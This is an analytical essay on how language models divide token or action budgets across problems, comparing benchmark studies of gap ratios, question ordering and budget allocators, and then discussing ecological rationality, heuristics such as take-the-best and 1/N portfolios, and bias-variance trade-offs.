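| Problem | Cheaper option | Dearer option |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% success at cost 5 | 90% success at cost 8 |
| B | 50% success at cost 2 | 55% success at cost 5 |

Equal shares of 5 yield 0.10 + 0.55 = 0.65 expected successes. The oracle spends 8 on A and 2 on B, for 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.4. A model that averages 0.7 has beaten equal shares and still achieved only half of what the oracle did. The benchmark's main measure is the gap ratio,

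gap ratio = (oracle score − contest score) / oracle score

which is 0.5 here. A model that matched the oracle would have a gap ratio of 0.

### What the models lost

The main results compare six models with the oracle in two settings, at two budgets and in three subjects, for a total of 72 comparisons. The oracle scored higher in 71 and tied in the other. Without tools, the models averaged 1.16 fewer correct answers per contest than the oracle. The gap ratio varied across the results.

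| Model and task | Budget | Contest score | Oracle score | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, programming, no tools | 80% (101,989 tokens) | 3.44 | 5.24 | 34% |
| GLM-5.2, programming, no tools | 80% (3,336 tokens) | 1.72 | 2.08 | 17% |
| GPT-5.5, abstract reasoning, no tools | 20% (36 tokens) | 0.34 | 1.94 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5, abstract reasoning, tools | 20% (2 actions) | 1.80 | 4.92 | 63% |
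| Claude Opus 4.8, abstract reasoning, tools | 20% (1 action) | 3.77 | 3.88 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mathematics, tools | 20% (1 action) | 4.46 | 4.46 | 0% |

GLM-5.2 has half the gap ratio of Qwen3.7-Max in programming, but it also solved half as many problems. A model that can do little with a given budget loses little by dividing that budget badly, so the gap ratio is meaningful only alongside the contest score.

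The 82% for GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking off, so in the tool-free setting their final answers counted against the budget, unlike those of the models with thinking on. Thirty-six tokens are barely enough to state six answers, which leaves almost no room to work them out.

Giving each problem an equal share of the budget sets a less demanding reference score than the oracle. Under moderate pressure without tools, equal shares beat three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, but four according to its results section. The comparison favors equal shares, though, because it counts a problem as solved if any one of the 25 single-problem runs got it right within a sixth of the contest budget. A problem that the model solves within that limit in only one run out of ten would be counted as solved 93% of the time.

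Wang and colleagues compared gap ratios with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks into one scale, to see whether more capable models divide their budgets better. Models within two points of each other on the index differed by up to 60.6 percentage points in gap ratio. The largest difference was between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in abstract reasoning with tools, where GPT-5.5 had a budget of two actions and Claude had one. Claude could average 3.77 correct answers with a single action only by answering most of the problems without computing anything. Because the budgets left almost nothing to divide, the difference may have more to do with readiness to answer without tools than with skill at dividing a budget.

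The data also don't rule out a link with general ability. The correlations are based on five models, and in programming with tools the more capable models tended to have smaller gaps (rank correlations of −0.8 and −0.9, neither statistically significant). All the models in the study were released before mid-July 2026, and stronger ones have come out since, so the scores describe only that generation.

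### How much of the gap comes from the oracle

The oracle has every response curve before it allocates any of the budget, but the model has to estimate from a problem's wording how much it will need. Suppose a model can't distinguish A from B in the small case above, so it gives 8 to one at random and 2 to the other. If A never succeeds with 2, and B does no better with 8 than with 5, the model averages (1.4 + 0.55)/2 = 0.975. Its gap ratio is then 30%, even though this average is much better than equal shares and may be close to the best anyone could do without knowing which problem is which.

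Luck also inflates the oracle's score, because the oracle maximises over success rates that come from only five runs each. Suppose a model solves every problem half the time, however much it spends. At the 80% budget, the oracle can choose either the 5% or the 10% level for each of the six problems. The observed rates at those two levels will scatter around 50%, and the higher of the two averages 62%. The oracle picks the higher rate each time, so its score is about 3.7 successes per contest when the true figure is 3. No allocation could do better than 3, yet a model that scored 3 would show a gap ratio of 20%. Six of the 18 tool-free gap ratios at the 80% budget are smaller than that. The real inflation is probably less, since problems that a model nearly always or almost never solves produce little scatter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the sampling error but don't correct for it. Choosing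 the levels with some of the runs and scoring the choice with the others would remove this bias.

Other features lower the oracle's score. It can choose only among the five levels, and if a run finishes under its limit, the oracle can't move the unused budget to another problem, as a model in a contest can.

The published numbers are also inconsistent with the stated rule. Under that rule, the smallest nonzero spending level uses a quarter of the 20% budget, so the oracle can fund at most four problems and can't score above 4. But three of its tool-free averages at that budget are higher than 4 (4.02, 4.06 and 4.30). Either these scores or the description of the rule must be wrong.

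The 71 out of 72 figure is still meaningful, but for these reasons a small gap is weak evidence of poor allocation, and a large gap needs other evidence to support it.

### Same questions, different order

One can test how a model allocates its budget without an oracle by keeping the questions the same and changing what a good allocation would be. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each exam had a single token budget, and the models could see how many points each question was worth. The researchers then rearranged the same questions and changed the points.

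The models mostly worked through the questions in the order printed. The correlation between a question's place in the exam and its place in the model's working order was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Later questions got fewer tokens, and this pattern was stronger when more questions shared the same budget. The correlation between position and tokens was −0.17 with five questions and −0.48 with twenty. A question's points had little correlation with the tokens it got (0.00 with five questions and 0.11 with twenty).

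In the most informative condition, the easy questions were worth the most points. When the easy questions came first, working in order was nearly the best policy. When Fan and colleagues put the hard, low-scoring questions first, the two strongest models, both versions of DeepSeek-V4, still worked roughly in order and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower. Lack of ability can't explain the drop, because the models, questions and points were the same in both orders. The five smaller models mostly scored about the same either way.

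Fan and colleagues also looked at which questions a model worked on seriously. They calculated each question's value by dividing its points by the tokens the model used on it in a separate run with a generous limit, and set the value to zero if the model still got the question wrong. In ten-question exams, the questions a model worked on seriously overlapped by 59% with the highest-value questions, exactly what chance would give, and by 76% with the questions printed first. A single run is a noisy measure of how many tokens a question needs, which pulls the 59% figure towards chance, but the 76% figure doesn't depend on that measure. On average, 32% of the tokens went to questions that the model couldn't solve even with the generous limit.

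Wang and colleagues also found that models kept to the order in which problems were given. They shuffled the problems independently of difficulty, yet without tools every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets. At the 20% budget, models spent between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, compared with an even share of 16.7%.

Fan and colleagues also test equal shares more fairly, because they ran each question separately with its share of the tokens. With five questions, the models scored an average of 2.6 points higher when they divided the budget themselves. With ten, there was little difference. With twenty, all seven models scored lower than with equal shares, by an average of 5.0 points. Some of that loss may come from answering all twenty questions in one run.

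### Effort on a single problem

These results may seem to conflict with *Are More Tokens Rational?*, in which Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) conclude that resource rationality emerges in language models without any training that rewards saving computation. In their task, the model sees a record of trials of a puzzle with 3 to 16 on-off variables, and has to find the two that determine the outcome by a logical rule. It can check pairs one at a time, or use each trial to cross off every pair it rules out. Models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families mostly checked pairs when there were three variables (and so three pairs), and moved towards crossing off as the number of pairs grew. This shift was weaker when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on", or its opposite, because a single trial then rules out fewer pairs.

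This shows that the models adapt their method to the problem, but not that they use computation efficiently. Hu and colleagues set no budget and no penalty for computation, and they didn't work out which method would have given the best result after subtracting such a penalty. They also acknowledge that longer reasoning may reflect difficulty keeping track of intermediate results rather than a deliberate use of resources.

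The two findings are compatible. In the exams, models spent more tokens on harder questions, with a correlation of 0.33 when there were five questions and 0.11 when there were twenty. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a reaction, in which a model keeps going once it is already working on a hard question. The models were bad at deciding whether a question deserved the tokens more than the ones still to come.

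Waste on one task also has a measure of its own. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, propose

redundancy = (actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

where the minimum is the cost of the cheapest reliable way to do the task. An agent that spends five times the minimum has a redundancy of 4. The gap ratio fixes the budget and measures lost successes, while this measure takes successes and counts the excess cost. It leaves out failures, so it needs a success rate beside it. In Yin and Feng's simulation of 121 edits to software projects, a policy that read every file before acting solved every task with an average redundancy of 12.9. Another had a redundancy of only 1.29 but failed a third of the tasks. Their own method, which starts with a small search and widens it only if a check fails, solved everything with a redundancy of 0.55.

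These figures describe simple programmed policies, not deployed agents, and the costs come from weights that Yin and Feng chose. A major advantage of the simulation is that every policy can make the correct edit once it has seen the relevant code, so differences between policies can only come from where they looked.

### Poor allocation or poor ability?

Models differ in ability, so an evaluator has to distinguish poor allocation from an inability to solve the problems. A missed problem suggests poor allocation if the model can solve it when given it alone, using no more than the shared budget. In one programming contest described by Wang and colleagues, a DeepSeek model had ten actions for six problems. It spent all ten on one problem, writing and repairing a program that was still wrong at the end, and scored zero. In separate runs, it had solved four of the other problems in two actions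 each.

But the model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the budget, even on a problem it has solved before. It once solved a short programming problem in 173 tokens. In a contest, it spent roughly 322 tokens on the same problem and failed because it misread a condition, with most of its budget unused. The gap ratio counts this as a loss just like the other one.

Another possibility is that seeing six problems at once confuses the model. Wang and colleagues tested two models by showing them all six problems but asking them to solve only one, with a generous budget. Success rates fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and by 8.3 at worst, compared with when the models saw that problem alone. The extra text explains little of the gap for those models, although the test doesn't show whether having to produce six answers lowers success rates.

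The best evidence comes from changing how the budget is allocated while keeping the model the same. Wang and colleagues required the model, in the agentic setting, to spend one action on every problem before spending a second on any. At the 20% budget, this rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10, against an oracle score of 4.90. The model with the rule is a program that runs on the same budget without advance knowledge of the curves, so a score of 4.10 was attainable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro by itself therefore achieved at most 63% of the attainable score, and this bound doesn't depend on the oracle.

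Wang and colleagues tested the rule on three models, along with a version that also limited repeated checking of a finished answer. At least one version improved the score in six of the nine combinations of model and subject, including all three in programming. In abstract reasoning, the original rule lowered the score of Tencent's Hy-3 from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers suggest that a quick try is informative in programming, where the code either compiles and passes a test or doesn't, but much less informative in the other subjects.

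Telling a model to plan has a weaker effect. When Fan and colleagues added an instruction to plan token spending wisely, their five smaller models did serious work on 54% of the questions in the longest exams, up from 40%. The models spread their tokens across more questions but gave no more weight to how many points each question was worth.

### Allocators and training

A separate program can also divide the budget before the model starts. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this by putting a price on tokens. Each question gets the number of tokens that maximises its expected benefit minus their total price, or none if the price exceeds the benefit at every amount. The program then adjusts the price until the total allocation fits the budget. This price corresponds to the cost in the value of computation, but it depends on how much the other questions could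 benefit from the same tokens.

The method works on the small case with problems A and B. At a price of 0.10 per unit, spending 8 on A has a net value of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, while spending 5 has a negative net value. For B, spending 2 has a net value of 0.30 and spending 5 only 0.05. Each problem's best option can be found without looking at the other, and together they use exactly 10 units. A smaller budget would require a higher price. At 0.12, even spending 8 on A has a net value of −0.06, so A gets nothing.

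Wan and colleagues' program has no access to the success rates, so it uses a small language model to predict how many tokens each question needs. With an average of 256 tokens per question, it raised accuracy on a mixed set of mathematics questions from 3.0% under equal shares to 14.6%. An oracle given the true solution lengths reached 19.0%. With 2,048 tokens per question, the gain over equal shares was only 1.2 percentage points. Equal shares can leave almost every question unfinished when tokens are scarce, so it helps to give up on some questions and spend their tokens on the rest.

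*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to decide for itself how to spend its tokens. The model, a very small one with 1.5 billion parameters, answers three mathematics problems in a fixed order, with one token budget for all three. Before each problem, it must either predict its level of token use or declare that it will skip the problem. It first learns from examples labelled with the number of tokens their solutions took. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for each correct answer for which it also predicted the level of token use correctly.

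On three-problem exams with a budget of 512 tokens and the harder problems first, training raised the average number of correct answers from 0.15 to 0.93. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters, averaged 0.49 under the same conditions. The trained model also outperformed the untrained one on exams of four and five problems, which had not been part of the training.

Better allocation explains only part of the improvement. When the easy problems came first, so that working in order was already sensible, training still raised the score from 0.55 to 1.08. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from shorter or more accurate solutions. Predicting token use isn't always necessary. At the 1,024-token budget used in training, a version that learned only from correct answers scored slightly higher than the version that predicted token use, 1.19 to 1.12. At 512 tokens, the version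 that predicted token use was well ahead, 0.93 to 0.68.

Zhao and colleagues measure allocation by the share of its score that a model loses when it sees the same problems in a different order instead of from easy to hard. This shows how sensitive the model is to order, but a model that scores equally badly in both orders shows no loss. With 1,024 tokens and problems of mixed difficulty, one prompting method cut the loss from 17% to 5% while the score fell from 0.60 to 0.43.

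## Ecological rationality, or rules that fit their environment

Researchers who study ecological rationality judge a decision rule by how well it works in the environment where an agent uses it. For example, two DeepSeek models worked through exams in the printed order, which suited them when the easy, high-scoring questions came first, but they lost points when the hard, low-scoring ones did.

Suppose the delivery agent follows the rule "take the ring road unless there was a jam yesterday", and hears about jams on the radio whichever road it takes. Jams still happen on one morning in five. If they come at random, the rule averages 28.8 minutes, slightly worse than the 28 minutes from always taking the ring road. Now suppose jams come in runs, with a 60% chance of a jam the morning after one and a 10% chance on any other morning. One morning in five still has a jam, so always taking the ring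 road still averages 28 minutes, but the rule now averages 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 32 = 25.6 minutes. The agent can follow the rule without knowing any of these probabilities.

The psychologists Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) describe three readings of Simon's bounded rationality. One treats it as optimisation under constraints, which is close to resource rationality, and another treats it as a record of people's errors. The third, their own, is ecological rationality, which defines rationality as a fit between the structure of a mind and that of its environment.

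Researchers in ecological rationality study heuristics, which are rules that ignore part of the available information. A resource-rational agent may use a heuristic because the effort it saves outweighs the accuracy it loses. As Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) explain in *Ecological rationality and economics*, supporters of ecological rationality go further. They hold that in some environments a heuristic is more accurate than methods that use more information, so an agent should prefer it even when there is no need to save effort.

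### Small and large worlds

Part of the case for heuristics comes from a limit that Leonard Savage, the statistician who founded modern Bayesian decision theory, placed on his own work. In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore (2009) recounts that Savage thought it ridiculous to use the theory outside a small world, in which it is always possible to "look before you leap". A world is small if the agent can list every option, every possible state of the world and every consequence before it chooses, and large if it can't.

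The table of two routes and two kinds of morning describes a small world. A real town is a large world, where a burst pipe may close the town streets or roadworks may change how often jams occur. The agent can still write down a table and choose the action with the highest expected utility, but how well that action works on the road depends on what the table leaves out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies maximising expected utility once the agent has the right probabilities, but it doesn't show that maximising with the wrong ones beats a simple rule.

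*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* raises the same problem for inductive inference, where an agent has to work out the statistics of its environment from past observations. A foraging animal, for instance, has seen only some of the places where food turns up.

A Bayesian can reply that a large world becomes small once the agent gives some probability to everything that might happen. Solomonoff's prior does this, but no program can compute it, so real agents work with limited models. Simple rules can also leave out something important, so experiments are needed to show whether they do better in large worlds.

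### Which city is larger?

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) tested take-the-best, the best-known heuristic in this research, on German cities. The task is to judge which of two cities has more inhabitants, using yes-or-no facts about each city, called cues. A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city when only one of the two has the feature. For example, having a team in the top football league has a validity of 87%, because the city with the team is larger in 87% of such pairs.

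1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, look up the cue with the highest validity.
3. If one city has the feature and the other doesn't, or you don't know whether the other does, choose the city that has it and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next cue, and guess if you run out of cues.

Here are the facts for Hamburg and Cologne.

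| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no |
| Exposition site | 91% | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | 87% | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | yes | yes |
| State capital | 77% | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate | 75% | no | yes |
| University | 71% | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 56% | no | no |
| In former East Germany | 51% | no | no |

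The fifth cue is the first to separate the cities, so take-the-best chooses Hamburg and ignores every cue below it, including the licence plate, which favours Cologne. Hamburg is larger, with 1.65 million people to Cologne's 0.95 million. Someone who counted features would have found five for each city and had to guess. But take-the-best wrongly picks Leipzig over Bremen, which had about 40,000 more people, because only Leipzig was an exposition site.

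Gigerenzer and Goldstein used all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which form 3,403 pairs. They simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities and knew between 0% and 100% of the facts about the ones they recognised, with 500 simulated people for each combination. They compared take-the-best with five methods that use every available cue. Two count positive cues, one weighting them by validity and the other treating them equally. Two more do the same but also subtract negative cues. The fifth, multiple regression, fits a weight for each cue to the cities' actual populations.

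| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% |
| Weighted count of positive cues | 65.8% |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% |
| Simple count of positive cues | 65.6% |
| Weighted count, minus negative cues | 62.3% |
| Simple count, minus negative cues | 62.1% |

These are averages over all levels of knowledge. Take-the-best looked up 5.9 cue values per pair on average, out of a possible 20 (including whether the person recognised each city).

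The contest was closer to a tie than a victory. The last two methods lost ground because they sometimes chose an unrecognised city over a recognised one that had many negative cues. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the recognition step to these methods, the difference disappeared. The contest also didn't test prediction, because the regression was fitted to the same cities it then compared, and take-the-best's cue order came from those cities too. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos describe testing on new data as an important later improvement in this research. AI evaluators have the same reason to keep some test cases hidden from a coding agent.

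The count of 5.9 look-ups also leaves out the work of finding the cue order, which takes 30,627 comparisons when checking all nine cues on every pair. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's results suggest that the order matters less than one might expect, because a version that took the cues in random order still got 64.7% right.

That version can also be inconsistent, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. This violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, yet the version was only about one percentage point less accurate than the best methods. Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that accuracy and speed in real environments are more important tests of reasoning than internal consistency. Their result supports only the narrower claim that an agent can be inconsistent without losing much accuracy on this task. The inconsistency might do far more harm on a task where someone could exploit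 it, such as trading.

### Why ignoring information can help

If a method makes predictions from a limited sample, its expected squared error has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between a method's average prediction across all the samples it might have seen and the true average. Variance is how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome, which affects every method equally. Extra information usually reduces bias, but a method that has to estimate how to use it from a small sample will have more variance.

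For example, suppose a trip takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. One agent always predicts 31 minutes. Its bias is 1, and its variance is 0 because it ignores the data. Another agent predicts the average of the n trips it has seen, which has no bias but a variance of 9/n. A third agent predicts the midpoint between 31 and that average, so its bias is 0.5 and its variance is a quarter of 9/n. The table gives bias² plus variance for each agent, not including noise, which adds another 9 to each total.

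| Trips seen | Always 31 | Average of trips | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The fixed guess is always wrong by a minute, but it beats the average when there are fewer than nine trips. This would be true even if computing the average took no effort. The average beats the fixed guess when there are more than nine trips, and the midpoint beats both when the number of trips is moderate.

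In some environments, a heuristic can keep its variance low without adding bias. Suppose the best linear rule gives four yes-or-no cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first cue outweighs the other three combined (4 + 2 + 1 = 7), and each later cue also outweighs all those after it. A heuristic that checks the cues in this order and stops at the first one that separates the options therefore always gives the same answer as adding up all the weights. With weights of 8, 6 and 4, the second and third cues together could outweigh the first, so stopping early could give a different answer.

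Ortmann and Spiliopoulos list this condition, called non-compensatoriness, with two others that have the same effect. One is dominance, where one option is better on every cue, and the other is a looser version that uses running totals. They report that Özgür Şimşek found such conditions very common in 51 real datasets. In the median dataset, a heuristic that takes cues in order did as well as multiple regression in about 90% of cases.

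### Equal shares in a portfolio

Investors face the problem of variance when they divide their money among assets. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz derived the best portfolio for someone who cares only about the average and variance of the return. To apply his formula, an investor has to use past data to estimate each asset's average return and how the returns vary together. The 1/N heuristic avoids this estimation by putting an equal share into each of the N assets.

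*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example of how a small estimation error can ruin the optimal portfolio. Two assets both return 8% a year on average with a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money into it, financed by a negative holding of 535% in the other. This portfolio still returns 8% on average, because both assets do, but its volatility is about 26%, compared with 20% for equal shares.

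In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, the published version of that draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared equal shares with 14 optimising models, many of which correct for estimation error, on seven datasets. At each step, they used the previous 60 or 120 months of returns to compute each model's portfolio, then recorded its return in the following month. They compared Sharpe ratios (the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by its standard deviation), a measure of the investor's utility, and the amount of trading required. No model was consistently better than equal shares.

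In the 2006 draft, equal shares of US stock sectors achieve a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.19. Markowitz's formula achieves 0.38 with hindsight over the whole period, but only 0.08 when it uses only past data. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with returns like those of US stocks, the formula would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform equal shares for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50 assets.

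A later theoretical result explains where these numbers come from. Let S be the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio and δ the fraction of it that equal shares achieve. According to Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, when there are many assets, the formula needs more than roughly

N · (1 + δ²/S²) / (1 − δ²)

months of data. With S = 0.144, close to the figure for the S&P 500 share index, and δ = 0.85, this is about 3,200 months for 25 assets. If equal shares achieved only half of the best possible ratio, it would be 433 months, or 36 years. The famous 3,000 months therefore depend on the assumption that equal shares are already close to the best portfolio. Yuan and Zhou prove that they approach it as the number of assets grows, provided that a single common factor drives all the returns and the remaining risks cancel out.

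Equal shares do badly in other environments. *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the study with data up to 2023. No strategy won on every dataset and measure, but more strategies won on some of them than before. On a dataset of ten industry portfolios and the US stock market, Markowitz's formula had a Sharpe ratio of 0.06 after trading costs, against 0.22 for equal shares. On 24 portfolios based mainly on company size and valuation, the formula's ratio was 0.42, against 0.19 for equal shares. An evaluator who used only one of these datasets could have concluded that either method was better, depending on the dataset.

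### Forecasting influenza from one number

In 2009 Google researchers described Google Flu Trends, which estimated the share of visits to US doctors that were for influenza-like illness. They had built its model from the 45 search queries, out of 50 million, that best tracked the official figures. The model missed the swine flu outbreak that year. Google then expanded the model to about 160 variables, but it overestimated the share in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015.

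Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a heuristic that uses a single data point in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. The heuristic predicts that the share of doctor visits that are flu-related will be the same this week as last week. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publish last week's share each Friday. Across all weeks from March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

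Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute the result to instability. A model trained on years of winter outbreaks will miss one that comes in summer, and people may search for flu because of news reports. The heuristic has no parameters to fit, so it has no variance from fitting, and it adjusts to an outbreak within a week.

In *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, the economist Jennifer Castle doubts that simplicity explains the heuristic's success and asks whether adaptability does instead. Some of the original results support her doubt. A regression with two parameters, updated every week with the same latest figure that the heuristic uses, was about as accurate. An equally simple rule, which predicts the same share as a year earlier, had an average error of 0.73, almost twice that of Google's model. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues proposed another adaptable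 heuristic, which assumes that the latest change will repeat.

The choice of data also affects the ranking. The official figures are revised after their first release, and the main comparison used the final versions, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. With the first-release figures, the regression had the smallest average error at 0.24, followed by the heuristic at 0.27 and Google Flu Trends at 0.42. The regression still had a larger error than the heuristic in a typical week. Google's system did worst by every measure, but the evidence does not favour the heuristic over a small model that someone keeps up to date.

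All of these methods estimate the current week. A hospital that must hire nurses two months ahead needs a different forecast, and the one-week heuristic may be useless for that.

### Who picks the environment?

Any rule performs well in some environment. Even "choose the city that comes first in the alphabet" gets every answer right on a suitable list of pairs. Calling a rule ecologically rational therefore means little if its supporters can choose the environment after seeing the results. The same problem arises for resource rationality if they can set the penalties for using resources afterwards.

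Supporters of ecological rationality make the same complaint about earlier research on human error. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document systematic mistakes in people's judgments and compared them to optical illusions. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos object that optical illusions are rare outside the laboratory and seldom do harm there. They recommend testing people on a wide range of tasks, including real-life ones, instead of special cases where theories disagree.

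For heuristics, this means first defining a population of situations, then testing on all of it or a random sample. The city study did this by including every pair of large German cities, but someone still had to choose German cities as the population. A different method might perform best in a different population, as happened in the portfolio studies. Sampling prevents researchers from selecting favourable cases within a population, but the choice of population has to come from the purpose of the test. The right population is clear for a bank that wants to know how to invest in industry portfolios, but not for a developer who claims that an agent decides well in general.

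### Does success make a rule rational?

Critics argue that going from "this heuristic works" to "people ought to use it" commits the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what ought to be from what is. Evolution or habit might give an agent a rule that succeeds for reasons the agent doesn't understand, and the goal it succeeds at, such as having many descendants, may not be worth pursuing.

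One reply is that the "ought" depends on a goal as well as the success rate. If you want to know which city is larger, and one rule gives more correct answers than another without using more resources, you have a reason to use it. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos cite an argument by Gigerenzer and the philosopher Thomas Sturm that ecologically rational heuristics can both describe how people decide and prescribe how they should. This is reasonable once the goal is stated. A benchmark's scoring rule defines the goal, so a designer can say which decision rule scores best without settling whether anyone ought to care about the score.

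Ecological rationality may not fully replace the older standard. It measures success by average accuracy over an environment, which is expected utility with one point for each correct answer. Its explanation of why heuristics succeed, in terms of bias and variance, also comes from ordinary statistics. Supporters reject the idea that the agent itself should calculate expected utilities, or that its choices must be consistent, but the evaluator still uses probabilities and averages. Bounded optimality divides the work between designer and agent in a similar way.

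### Heuristics as very strong priors

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love challenged the idea that ignoring information is an advantage. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), they proved that counting cues and take-the-best are both limiting cases of Bayesian regression. The prior pulls the model's estimates towards a simple pattern. When the prior has zero strength, the model is ordinary regression and follows the data alone. As the prior's strength increases without limit, the data affect the weights less and less, and the model ends up making the same choices as the heuristic.

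A continuous range of models lies between the extremes, and in all of Parpart, Jones and Love's simulations, some model from the middle of the range did best. The three agents predicting trip times show how this can happen. With nine trips, the fixed guess and the average both have an error of 1, while the midpoint has an error of 0.5. Parpart, Jones and Love conclude that, if computation is no obstacle, an agent should give information less weight when data are scarce but never discard it. They think heuristics succeed because the assumptions built into them resemble the environment.

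A supporter of heuristics can answer that finding the right strength for the prior takes data and computation, and that the value that worked best in the past may be wrong after conditions change. Yuan and Zhou's portfolio results partly support both sides. Mixing equal shares with an estimated portfolio beat equal shares alone when there were few assets relative to the months of data, but not when there were many.

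A heuristic's win over a regression therefore doesn't show that ignoring information is best. The comparison should also include a method that uses the same information as the regression but gives it less weight. If the heuristic still wins on new data, the case for ignoring the information is much stronger.

### Choosing from the toolbox

No heuristic works everywhere, so an agent needs several and a way to choose among them. Gigerenzer (2008) compares this collection, which psychologists call the adaptive toolbox, to a handyman's toolbox, with different heuristics for different kinds of problem. Each heuristic is quick to use, but the agent must also have the right ones and pick one that suits the problem.

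Supporters of heuristics often appeal to "ought implies can", arguing that people can't carry out the calculations of ideal rationality but can use simple rules. In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021), Patricia Rich and colleagues proved that finding a toolbox of such rules that performs well in its environment is itself intractable in general. If P ≠ NP, no fast procedure can find one for every environment, whether by learning, evolution or deliberate design. The argument against ideal rationality therefore applies to ecological rationality too.

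Even for one heuristic, the number of possible cue orders grows quickly. Nine cues have 362,880 orders, which a computer can check in moments, but twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Ordering cues by validity avoids the search but doesn't guarantee the best order.

One reply is that a problem that is intractable in general can still have easy cases, as the travelling salesman problem does. Real environments may have a structure that makes good toolboxes easy to find, and an agent may need only a good toolbox, not the best one. Both claims are plausible, but supporters would have to show that they hold in particular environments. Examples of successful heuristics don't show this, because researchers found many of them by studying the task themselves.

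An evaluator can largely avoid the problem by running the agent's rule and its rivals in the same environment, which doesn't require knowing the best possible toolbox. The evaluator then learns which rule did better and by how much, but not how much better an undiscovered rule might do. If the agent has to choose its own rule, the test should include that choice, counting the time and computation it takes and any mistakes the agent makes.

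### Generating tasks with realistic statistics

An ecological test needs many tasks that resemble those in the agent's environment, and collecting them by hand is slow. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, used a language model to generate them. The model first generated a realistic problem, such as predicting someone's weight from the calories they eat, and then numbers to match. The researchers made about 10,000 tasks that involve learning how one quantity depends on another, and about 10,000 that involve sorting items into categories.

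They then compared the tasks with real datasets. About 75% of the generated relationships between quantities were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. The lines mostly sloped upwards and passed near the origin. In the category tasks, as in real ones, a few features provided most of the information for predicting the category.

Next, they trained a neural network on the generated tasks until it could learn a new task from a few examples without further changes to its weights. They call the result Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference (ERMI). Training pushed ERMI towards the best strategy for this mixture of tasks, without anyone giving it a heuristic. This approach combines the aims of ecological rationality with those of the optimising tradition.

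ERMI's fit to its environment made it behave more like people. Its average squared error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones, and people also learn rising lines more easily. In one experiment, people saw scattered points and drew the curve they thought lay behind them. When people continued the curve beyond the points, ERMI's mean squared difference from their answers was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a similar network trained on tasks from a hand-designed prior.

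These results show how closely ERMI matches people, who may or may not be choosing well. Its method of making tasks and checking their statistics is more useful for evaluating AI agents. The check is essential because a language model reproduces what people write about, and people write about some situations more than their frequency would justify. Collections of public datasets have their own selection effects. If a language model writes the tasks for an agent built on the same model, both may share the same mistaken assumptions about the world, and the agent would then score better than it would on real cases.

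### What an ecological test has to specify

The delivery agent shows how much detail such a test needs. A usable specification might test the agent on every weekday morning from January to June in one named town, with the days in their original order. The agent has last year's trip times and hears the traffic news at seven each morning. It loses a point for every minute on the road and another for every minute spent computing. It is compared with two simple rules, "always take the ring road" and "avoid the ring road after a jam", and with a statistical model fitted to last year's trips.

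The order of the mornings matters because it is part of the environment. If jams come in runs, "avoid it after a jam" averages 25.6 minutes. If the evaluator shuffles the mornings, as is common when preparing test data, the same rule averages 28.8 minutes and does worse than a rule that ignores the previous day's traffic. Shuffling leaves each morning's traffic unchanged but removes the pattern that the rule relies on.

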